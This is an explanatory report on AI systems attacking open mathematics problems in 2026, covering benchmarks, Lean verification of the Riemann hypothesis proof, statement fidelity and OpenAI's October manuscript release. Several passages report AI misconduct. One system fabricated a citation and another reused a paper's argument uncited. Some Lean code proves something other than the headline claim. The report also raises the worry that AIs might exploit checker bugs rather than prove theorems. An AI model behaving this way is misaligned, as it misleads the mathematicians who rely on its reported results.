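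The systems did best where the literature contained something similar. Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had settled in a 2025 paper. Three systems solved it, all by adapting that paper's argument. ProofCouncil's solution followed parts of the paper line by line and reused its labels, but never cited it. The referees noted that a journal would probably have immediately rejected such a paper from a human author.

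It passed anyway, because the organisers had told referees not to mark a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. A pass therefore means that the referees accepted the mathematics, but not that they recommended publication. For example, the referees agreed that the proof in the UCLA solution to Problem 7 was correct but did not meet publication standards.

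Failed solutions tended to go through the routine steps in great detail and skip the hardest one. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4 quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, and attributed it to one of Guth's own papers, which doesn't contain it. Momus based its answer to Problem 10 on an invented definition, and on Problems 1 and 8 it tried to prove the opposite of what is true.

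Other errors were much harder to see. At the decisive step of its answer to Problem 5, ChatGPT applied a theorem as if it held at every starting point, when it holds only at almost every one. The organisers remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this mistake. Missing or incorrect references were more common than any single mathematical error, and referees flagged them in nine of ChatGPT's ten solutions.

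### How far the referees agreed

In the editors' summaries, referees disagreed about how serious a solution's flaws were, but never about whether it should pass. One referee rated ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1 essentially flawless, and another asked for minor revisions. On Problem 8, the referees debated whether ProofCouncil's answer needed major revisions or deserved rejection, because it relied on a supposedly known result that nobody had proved. The referees thought the result was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof.

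This is good agreement by journal standards, but the referees were not fully independent. They worked in the same building for two days and could ask each other mathematical questions. The people who wrote the problems had also suggested the referees, and one referee on Problem 2 was evidently Schwartz.

AI graders may be more lenient than experts. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later ran a new system, Ansatz, on the same ten problems and recorded ten passes, one for a partial result. An AI verifier judged the proofs, and they warn that its verdicts differ from expert validation. Several of them had built the UCLA harness that earned five passes from the human referees. Ansatz may well be better than that harness, but nobody can tell by how much without expert grading.

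### Four months later

Scores on a third test, in October, were higher than those in June. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra among other models, solved nine of ten new problems, and that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. This time the human proofs were up to 12 pages long, and wrong answers earned negative marks to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof.

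First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists three other entrants. MerLean came from an academic team. Anthropic's Siege left some problems unanswered. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none of the problems, and all its submissions contained major errors.

The problems were new, so the rise from five to seven for OpenAI's model doesn't measure progress alone, but it is consistent with the other developments that autumn. Citations also improved substantially but were still a weakness. Referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

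### Formal proof search

First Proof needed 30 experts to grade 39 solutions. Researchers who want to test AI on hundreds of problems can use Lean to check the proofs. A language model starts from a Lean statement of the conjecture and writes a proof in Lean. If the proof fails, Lean returns an error message showing where, and the model revises the proof. This repeats until Lean accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

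For example, suppose the model is trying to prove that x + y = y + x, but cites the library's rule for regrouping three numbers instead of its rule for swapping two. Lean rejects the line and shows what the cited rule proves and what the theorem requires. The model can use the mismatch to choose the right rule. The loop works the same way on a research problem, except that the proof has many more steps and most of the model's attempts fail.

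*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's large-scale test of this method. The system, AlphaProof Nexus, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the proofs, according to The Decoder. It resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5 percent), and two of the nine had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), or 9 percent. A much simpler agent, which only alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean, solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

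"Nine open problems solved" is a generous description. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 items were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine successes belong to seven problems, and the system unambiguously resolved four of those. Whether it resolved a fifth depends on what Erdős meant by "density". It settled two of the three parts of a sixth and proved only a variant of the seventh. These qualifications don't make the proofs wrong.

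Later models have resolved far more of the OEIS conjectures than AlphaProof Nexus did. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to general-purpose language models with a few basic tools, and they resolved 147, or 30 percent. On a random sample of 100, with a larger budget, the best model resolved 44. Neither a library of 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate agent raised the score on that sample, so most of the improvement seems to have come from better models.

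These percentages are weak evidence of how often AI succeeds on important problems. Adamczewski describes the conjectures' significance as uncertain, and most have probably received little attention. Many may have been open only because nobody had tried them.

### Solved already

Lists of open problems can also include problems that have already been solved. In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" on Bloom's website of Erdős problems means, in practice, that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems had this label. That same month, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of them.

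Google DeepMind's study in early 2026 shows how much this can matter. It ran Aletheia, a research agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical language, on 700 problems labelled open. An AI verifier screened the answers first, and human experts then judged the ones that survived. Jiang and colleagues, in *From Solvers to Research*, describe what was left:

| Stage | Problems |
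|---|---|
| Labelled open and given to the agent | 700 |
| Addressed, after AI screening and expert review | 13 |
| Of these, already solved in the literature | 8 |
| Of these, solved by the agent in a seemingly new way | 5 |

By Liu's count, Aletheia solved four open problems. Jiang and colleagues explain why 13 out of 700, a figure sometimes used to summarise the Aletheia study, is not a success rate. The 13 include successful literature searches as well as new proofs, and the 700 include an unknown number of problems that were not really open. Counting only the five seemingly new solutions gives 0.7 percent. That figure is now dated, because it describes an agent from the start of a year in which models improved greatly.

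Finding eight forgotten solutions was useful, but it is a mistake to report such a result as a discovery. This nearly happened with problem 397, which has its origins in a Chinese Olympiad selection test. The mistake recurs because a search for the problem often misses the answer. Erdős posed many of his questions in passing, and the people who later answered them sometimes didn't know he had asked. Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had settled problem 1089.

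A model may have been trained on such a paper and reproduce its argument without identifying the source, and the user may not notice. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't reveal the earlier source, as Axiom's rediscovery of Mirsky's theorem showed. Problems outside Erdős's can also have overlooked answers. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, removed a question taken from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list in group theory, after an audit found the answer in the literature.

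Tao's public log of AI contributions to Erdős problems sorts them into solutions with no known precedent, solutions for which someone has found earlier work, literature searches, and formalisations. An entry can be reclassified when someone finds an older paper, so every claim of novelty in the log is provisional. Jiang and colleagues call the log an observational register because it contains only what people chose to report, which leaves out most failed attempts. The log is useful for correcting announcements of AI successes, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate because the total number of attempts is unknown.

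### Problems chosen for their importance

Bloom long objected to measuring AI progress by the number of solved Erdős problems, because the problems differ so much in difficulty and interest. Many of the ones AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom went through 652 open problems and picked 68 conjectures that seemed the hardest and most interesting, and for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. All 68 were open in August 2026.

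Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3 percent. Two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable resolved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then fail to translate it into Lean, especially if Mathlib lacks the background results.

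One of the two successes was problem 74, about infinite networks in which any finite part needs only two colours after a few links are removed. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, no matter how slowly the number of removed links grew with the size of the part. GPT-6 Astra proved that if the number grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice.

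With further attempts and larger budgets, the same model brought its total to five. These runs don't count toward the official score, but they show how much luck was involved. The model solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and two others in one of three attempts each. It made 172 attempts at another 56 conjectures, between two and five on each, and solved none. Repetition helped with a few borderline problems, but most of the list was beyond the model.

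Problem 1 is fairly well known and dates from 1931. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by constructing sets whose largest number is an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

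The same generation of models resolved 44 percent of a sample of little-studied conjectures and 3 percent of a list of problems that an expert had chosen for their importance. The budgets and models were not identical, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main explanation, so a success rate means little without a description of the problems.

Unlike most announcements, OpenAI's October release of AI-written manuscripts included the number of problems the model had attempted. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the release covered 372 of about 4,000 attempted problems, or about 9 percent, compared with 45 percent in an earlier announcement.

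## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

Several of the tests above counted a problem as solved once Lean accepted a proof, but Lean does not check whether the formal theorem matches the written one, a property called statement fidelity.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) divides any automatic check into a claim, an artefact and a verdict. The claim is what the author states in the paper, the artefact is what the computer runs (here, a theorem written in Lean), and the verdict is what the computer reports. Lean prevents errors between artefact and verdict, where the checker accepts an invalid proof, but not errors between claim and artefact, where the Lean theorem differs from the written one.

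The Riemann hypothesis shows how well mathematicians can close both gaps when they try. Nobody has read all of Alpöge and Claude's proof, which fills 17 million lines in 175,187 files. But *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities from the day after the release, expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging AI-written Lean code. The joint statement, published nine days later, answers them. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises the questions. They ask if the Lean statement means the same as the written theorem, if the files compile, if the result they prove is really that statement, and if the proof exploits a kernel bug.

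### How people checked 17 million lines

The zeta function takes complex numbers as input, and its zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its zeros have real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib already contained a formal version of this, which takes up one line after its name:

| Part of the formal statement | Meaning |
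|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any later negative even number, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

The next step is to compile the code, which turns the source files into complete low-level proofs and reports any errors. This can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and the company had to give him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and reported no errors.

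Lean can then list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Most proofs in Mathlib use up to three standard ones. These axioms let a proof treat two statements that imply each other as equal, pick an element from any nonempty collection, and treat equivalent objects as the same, as with 1/2 and 2/4. The list would show if an author had added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom or left a step blank with the word `sorry`. The MIT mathematician Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof used only the three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that its 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition in them.

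A codebase this large could still redefine a familiar term somewhere, so that the final theorem looked right but meant something else. To rule this out, members of the Lean community wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, and the two versions matched. In *Updates*, a developer at Axiom recommends a similar arrangement for every AI-written formalisation and describes a public registry where human experts can approve the statements.

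The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that Lean users had long been advised to run several independently written checkers on the same proof, because a bug in one would probably not be in the others. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people feared that an AI would exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI do this without being asked to, but the number of bugs people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers spiked briefly.

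Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own reliability. If ordinary set theory is sound, con-leche cannot accept a proof of a false statement. This also protects against a flaw in Lean's logic itself, which running more checkers built on the same logic would not do.

Sutherland's page gives these results from the day of the release:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
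|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | All 175,187 files | Accepted |
| lean4lean | All 175,187 files | Accepted, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| nanoda, written in Rust | The exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche | The exported proof | Accepted in a little over 3 minutes on 64 threads |

The exported proof is a 62-gigabyte data file with no runnable code, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere with the programs that checked it. An older version of con-leche neither accepted nor rejected the proof because it did not support one of the definitions.

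Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo repeated the compilation, the axiom listing, the kernel's check and the nanoda run without errors. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Anthropic's own Claude Code to run the checks. Nobody has to take their word for the results, though, because the files and instructions are public and many other people have compiled the code.

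### Why a short statement is enough

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two short files contain the whole claim. The other 175,185 files only support it. If one of those supporting files contained an invalid step, the check would fail. The file could not change the theorem unnoticed, because the theorem is in the two files that people can read.

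Artificial Wasteland's web page *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of statements, or 24 with the list of axioms. It tests the claim by removing one clause at a time. Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement is false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2.

The clause `s ≠ 1` is needed because of how Lean handles undefined values. The zeta function grows without limit near 1 and has no value there. But every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib's version returns about −0.977 at 1. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who built it, have explained that this number results from Lean's convention that 1/0 = 0.

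Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis lacked the clause, as Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been false. Since the value is not 0, the versions with and without the clause are equivalent, which can be proved in Lean.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published the formal statement in a refereed journal 16 months before Alpöge's release, when no one yet had a proof. They therefore could not have worded it to suit the proof, which makes it much better evidence than a statement an AI writes alongside its own proof.

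A reader of the 24 lines still has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which depends on many other definitions. Mathlib is a good place for such a definition because people keep using it. The library has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Loeffler and Stoll used the same theory to prove a classical theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions. If the definition were wrong, some well-known facts about the function would probably have been impossible to prove.

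Alpöge's release also includes three statements of its own about Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Two of the statements consider only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland proves in Lean that some of these functions have zeros with real part exactly 0, so those two statements would have been false with "at least 0" in place of "more than 0".

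A small doubt can remain even when two formal statements have identical text, because the definitions they rely on may differ. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic published a much shorter version of the proof, built on a different version of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions were the same but some lower-level ones were not, and has not formally checked that the two sets of statements are equivalent. Each version has passed its own checks, so the doubt is about whether they prove exactly the same theorem.

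### When the statement is long, or states something else

Mathlib covers most of mathematics less well than it covers the zeta function. Buzzard points to a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond what Mathlib contains. Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, also needs many extra definitions. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of them, in a library that AI wrote. When Buzzard posted the guide in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

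Buzzard thinks the best evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof does rule out some mistakes in the statement, but not all. If the definition of a sporadic group left out the real group, the list would be incomplete and the theorem would be false, so no proof could exist. But if a definition were too broad, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof would not reveal the mistake.

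Sometimes the Lean code proves a different result from the one in the paper's headline. By Buzzard's count, this happens with about 38 of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only its Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think it did.

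Small projects have this problem too. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the site applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

### A number that does not exist

An error in a formal statement often makes the statement false, and the failure to prove it then reveals the error. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This version is therefore false and has no valid proof, even though its definition compiles.

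The more dangerous errors produce something true. Suppose an author defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra looks harmless, but every natural number is the sum of itself and 0, so n does not exist and the equation is not about any number.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how a translation of this example can pass Lean's check. The translation uses a Mathlib function called `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty, as it is here. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1, and accepts the theorem. The Lean version is correct, although the original text contains a mistake.

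A careful translator could instead use `Nat.find`, which requires a proof that a number with the given property exists before it returns the smallest one. No such proof is possible here, so the code would not compile. Someone who sees only whether the checker accepted the proof cannot tell which function the translator chose.

A single wrong word can have the same effect. If an AI translates "there are infinitely many odd numbers" as "there are infinitely many prime numbers", Lean will accept a proof, because the second sentence is also true.

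### The two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof

Formalisation by AI, or autoformalisation, has made such errors matter more because there is now much more code to check. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's system produced the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that go by this name. One is to find any Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem, using the written proof as a guide. The other is to translate the written text itself, including every definition and step. Finding a Lean proof does not show that the written argument is right.

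In one example, ChatGPT was given a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Asked to write the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and Lean accepted the proof, but the argument ChatGPT was asked to translate is still wrong.

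The main case Bastounis and colleagues examine is OpenAI's September proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an outside force, can break down in finite time. OpenAI released the proof both as a paper and as Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues compared individual steps in the two versions and describe two mismatches in detail.

One difference between the paper and the Lean proof is in a lemma about the equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction and F is a smooth function that repeats in two dimensions. The lemma limits how large the derivatives of φ can be. According to the paper, controlling the first m derivatives of φ requires controlling m + 4 derivatives of F. The corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5.

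The difference comes from splitting F into waves. For a wave of frequency k, taking m derivatives multiplies its size by up to |k|ᵐ, and solving the equation can multiply it by another factor of |k|. Controlling m + 4 derivatives of F reduces the wave's size by a factor of |k|^(m+4), leaving about 1/|k|³. This is small enough for the sum over all frequencies in two dimensions to be finite. The Lean proof uses a bound of 1/|k|⁴, which is stronger than necessary and requires control of one more derivative of F.

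The other mismatch is in a step towards showing that two solutions of the equations are the same. Both versions limit the effect of pressure near the edge of a region of size R, using different formulas:

Paper: (C/R) · [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]

Lean: C · [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)]

C is a constant, B measures the size of the difference between the two solutions in the region, and A measures how steeply that difference varies. A appears in the Lean bound because the Lean proof splits up the integral differently and uses other inequalities. Neither bound is simply a weaker form of the other, since the paper's bound does not need A, while the Lean bound holds at every moment in time instead of almost every moment.

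Neither mismatch refutes OpenAI's result. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the formal proof establishes the theorem: "The Lean code merely tells us that the theorem is correct". The mismatches also don't show that the paper's lemmas are false. The paper's four-derivative estimate may be correct, but a mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere can't cite the Lean code as proof and has to read the written argument.

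The paper describes the search for mismatches as delicate and very time-consuming, but it also shows GPT-6 Astra identifying each of these two in about three minutes. The prompts named the passages and said that the user suspected a bad translation, so this is not a fair test of whether AI can find such problems unprompted. It does suggest that AI can make the search much faster, provided that people check the answers.

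Formalising a text statement by statement can also expose a bad proof. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, a 940-page human-written proof by Alessandro Masullo also appeared. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their AI agents formalised it, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. They were testing the text as written, so an AI that quietly repaired errors in it would have defeated the purpose.

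### What the impossibility theorem does and does not imply

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a translation is faithful. They generalise the example of the number that does not exist. Their version uses a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients in ten variables, n and x₁ to x₉, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x₉. A translation that uses `sInf` is faithful only if such an n exists.

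The proof relies on a well-known result that for any computer program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. So the equation has no solution for some n exactly when the program runs forever on some input. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether such an input exists, even with a device that solved the halting problem, the question of whether a given program stops on a given input.

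The paper builds a sequence of ever harder versions of this problem by allowing more complicated definitions, and on this basis it calls faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem". The theorem is narrower than that wording suggests. It concerns a translator that must handle every possible input and always give a definite answer, so it does not rule out one that is right whenever it answers and sometimes outputs "don't know".

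It also doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice. The paper's own example can be settled in one line, since n = n + 0. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, even though the halting problem is also unsolvable in general. Most papers don't define objects whose existence is that hard to determine, and mathematicians normally have to prove that what they define exists. A translator that always used `Nat.find` would keep that requirement, because `Nat.find` needs a proof that the number exists. It would get stuck on some definitions, but only because of an unsolved mathematical problem that would also stop a human translator.

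A failed project at Meta is better evidence of a practical problem. In the spring of 2026, Meta's researchers announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Hales, writing in October, still lists this among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who found the code badly wrong. The researchers had reported that 56 percent of the target statements in one book were formalised. Jack McCarthy, who checked that book, said none were formalised accurately. The project relied mostly on other AI systems to test whether the translations were faithful.

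### An audit with five verdicts

Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure for checking what Lean does not. They call an artefact statement-faithful if it establishes the author's claim with the same objects, assumptions and conclusion, and argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. Someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true needs only statement fidelity. For the Riemann hypothesis, that was all anyone could check at first, because Alpöge released no written argument. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that an AI-written prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge considered it unreadable.

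The audit begins by freezing the claim in the author's own words, so that nobody can later replace it with an easier one. The auditor, who may be an AI, then extracts the claims from the source again and maps each one to the artefact meant to check it. The auditor sees the frozen claim, the source and the final artefacts, but not the reasoning of whoever built the artefacts.

Next come mechanical checks for extra axioms, blank steps and default values such as the 0 that `sInf` returns for an empty set. The auditor translates each artefact literally back into ordinary language, and then changes one assumption or constant at a time and reruns the check. If the proof still passes without an assumption that should matter, something is wrong. Artificial Wasteland did much the same thing to the Riemann statement. Finally, the auditor compares the new map with the one from the original run, logs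 every difference and proposes a verdict for each claim. If several verdicts apply, the one highest in this table counts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else | "Prime" in place of "odd" |
| Undecided | Nobody can yet establish whether the artefact is faithful | A claim with two possible readings |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | A correctly stated theorem for which the AI finds no proof |
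| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument | The corrected factorisation of x³ − x² − x + 1 |
| Faithful | The audit found no difference | Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis |

A single verdict for a whole paper would be misleading. For example, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem would probably get "proof changed", while the lemma with one derivative too many would get "statement changed".

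People make the decisions at four points. They state the claims before the run, review how the system interpreted them, decide what to do about each mismatch, and accept or reject the final verdicts. A small trial shows why this is necessary. Eigner and colleagues gave their software the claim that the maximum of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788…. The software tested 0.37 both as an exact value and as a rounded one. Lean disproved the exact reading and proved the rounded one, but only the author knows which was intended.

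This is a better argument for human involvement than the impossibility theorem, which Eigner and colleagues also cite. An author can say what they meant by a sentence, but people have no special ability to decide whether an arbitrary ten-variable equation has solutions.

There is little evidence so far about how well the procedure works. The trial covered two short claims and stopped before the audit, so Eigner and colleagues have not measured how many mismatches the audit would catch or how long it would take. The same AI wrote the Lean code, the literal translations and the code for the other tools, so it could make the same mistake in all of them. Eigner and colleagues suggest having a different model or a human reviewer repeat the audit on a sample of the claims.

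## What happened when hundreds of AI papers came out at once?

Eigner and colleagues tried their checking procedure on two short claims. A month earlier, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI had posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The same internal model that produced the company's Navier–Stokes proof in September had written them. OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 families, each about one open problem or a few closely related ones, and named no human authors. The release is the largest test so far of whether mathematicians can check AI-written papers at scale.

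### One problem, one prompt, one agent

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems while evaluating it. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, whereas a large swarm of agents had worked on the Navier–Stokes proof. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the October release took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. That average excludes the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model produced nothing worth releasing.

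Two results did not follow the standard procedure. One is a theorem about the zeros of the zeta function. A person edited its write-up for readability, and Leech and colleagues suspect that the result took far more than three hours of computing. The other is a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects.

A family often contains several papers because the model proved related results separately. For example, the main paper in one family proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in computer science. The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many simple constraints, each linking two unknowns. It says that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always tell a puzzle in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from one in which almost none can.

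Other papers in the family prove some of the conjecture's best-known consequences directly. One is about choosing as few points of a network as possible so that every link touches a chosen point. A simple method never uses more than twice the necessary number, and the paper shows that no efficient method can guarantee a smaller factor, again unless P = NP. Experts already knew that this would follow from the conjecture, but the direct proof doesn't rely on the conjecture, so the result could still have held if the main paper had turned out to be wrong.

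### What came out

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 families in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. At the lighter end is a game like noughts and crosses in which one player tries to complete a winding shape of six squares called Snaky. The manuscript's answer is that 21 moves are enough. Some of the most prominent results are much closer to the centre of mathematics:

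| Result | What it means | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| The zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | The primes are spread more evenly than anyone had been able to prove | Yes |
| The irrationality exponent of π is 2 | Only finitely many fractions p/q are within 1/q³ of π, as 355/113 is | Yes |
| The exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4 | Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes roughly n^2.25 steps at most, against n³ by the school method | Yes |
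| The Mahler conjectures | The volume of a convex shape times the volume of its dual cannot fall below a certain value | For symmetric shapes only |
| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | No algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions | No |
| Kakeya sets in four dimensions | A set that contains a unit segment in every direction has the full dimension, 4 | No |

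Some of this work was quickly superseded, including the first result. Apart from the trivial zeros, every zero of the zeta function has a real part between 0 and 1. The first result, proved in October, ruled out real parts above 7/8. Because the zeros are placed symmetrically around 1/2, it also ruled out real parts below 1/8, which eliminated a quarter of the strip. Earlier proofs had excluded only a sliver that narrows as the imaginary part grows. Six weeks after the October theorem, Alpöge and Claude proved that all these zeros have real part exactly 1/2, which includes the earlier theorem as a special case.

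The proof of the matrix result establishes the bound without giving an algorithm, as Xie (2026) notes in *What the Machine Invented*, a survey of 38 prominent families. Programmers who want to multiply matrices faster still have to find the algorithm that the theorem implies must exist.

### Nine percent of what?

Dividing 372 families by about 4,000 problems gives a success rate of 9.3 percent. A success here doesn't always mean a solution, though. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's description of the results, which is that they "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems. Leech and colleagues break the company's claims down further:

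| Outcome | Share of the 372 | Approximate number | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 63% | 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases solved | 27% | 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 10% | 37 | 0.9% |

The rate for full solutions is therefore about 6 percent, before any allowance for errors.

Counterexamples make up 78 of the 372 results, or 21 percent. This is a separate way of dividing the results, because a counterexample can settle a problem completely. In May, Gowers had taken comfort that the unit-distance result was only a disproof. By October, about four-fifths of the results were general arguments, which are much harder to attribute to patience and trial and error.

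Leech and colleagues also count apparent proofs of 90 problems from a list of the top 500 in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. If OpenAI posed all 500, the model succeeded on at least 18 percent of them, about twice its overall rate. This figure is hard to compare with the 3 percent that GPT-6 Astra achieved on the conjectures Bloom had picked for their importance. Adamczewski and Bloom counted only proofs that Lean had accepted, within a fixed budget, whereas the 90 include written proofs that nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed. An AI's ranking of important problems may also differ a lot from Bloom's.

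### How much of the release Lean has checked

Leech and colleagues put the share of the release with a complete Lean certificate at 42 percent. This figure seems to refer to the manuscripts rather than the 372 families, although it comes just after percentages that refer to the families. The first withdrawals left 719 manuscripts, and 42 percent of 719 is about 300, which is close to the 290 results with Lean code that Buzzard counted in November. For the families, 42 percent would be about 156.

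The 42 percent is best understood as a share of manuscripts. For 156 families to contain 290 papers with Lean code, nearly every paper in them would need its own formal proof, which isn't how the release works. In five of the families Xie examined, the Lean code covered only a companion result, not the main one.

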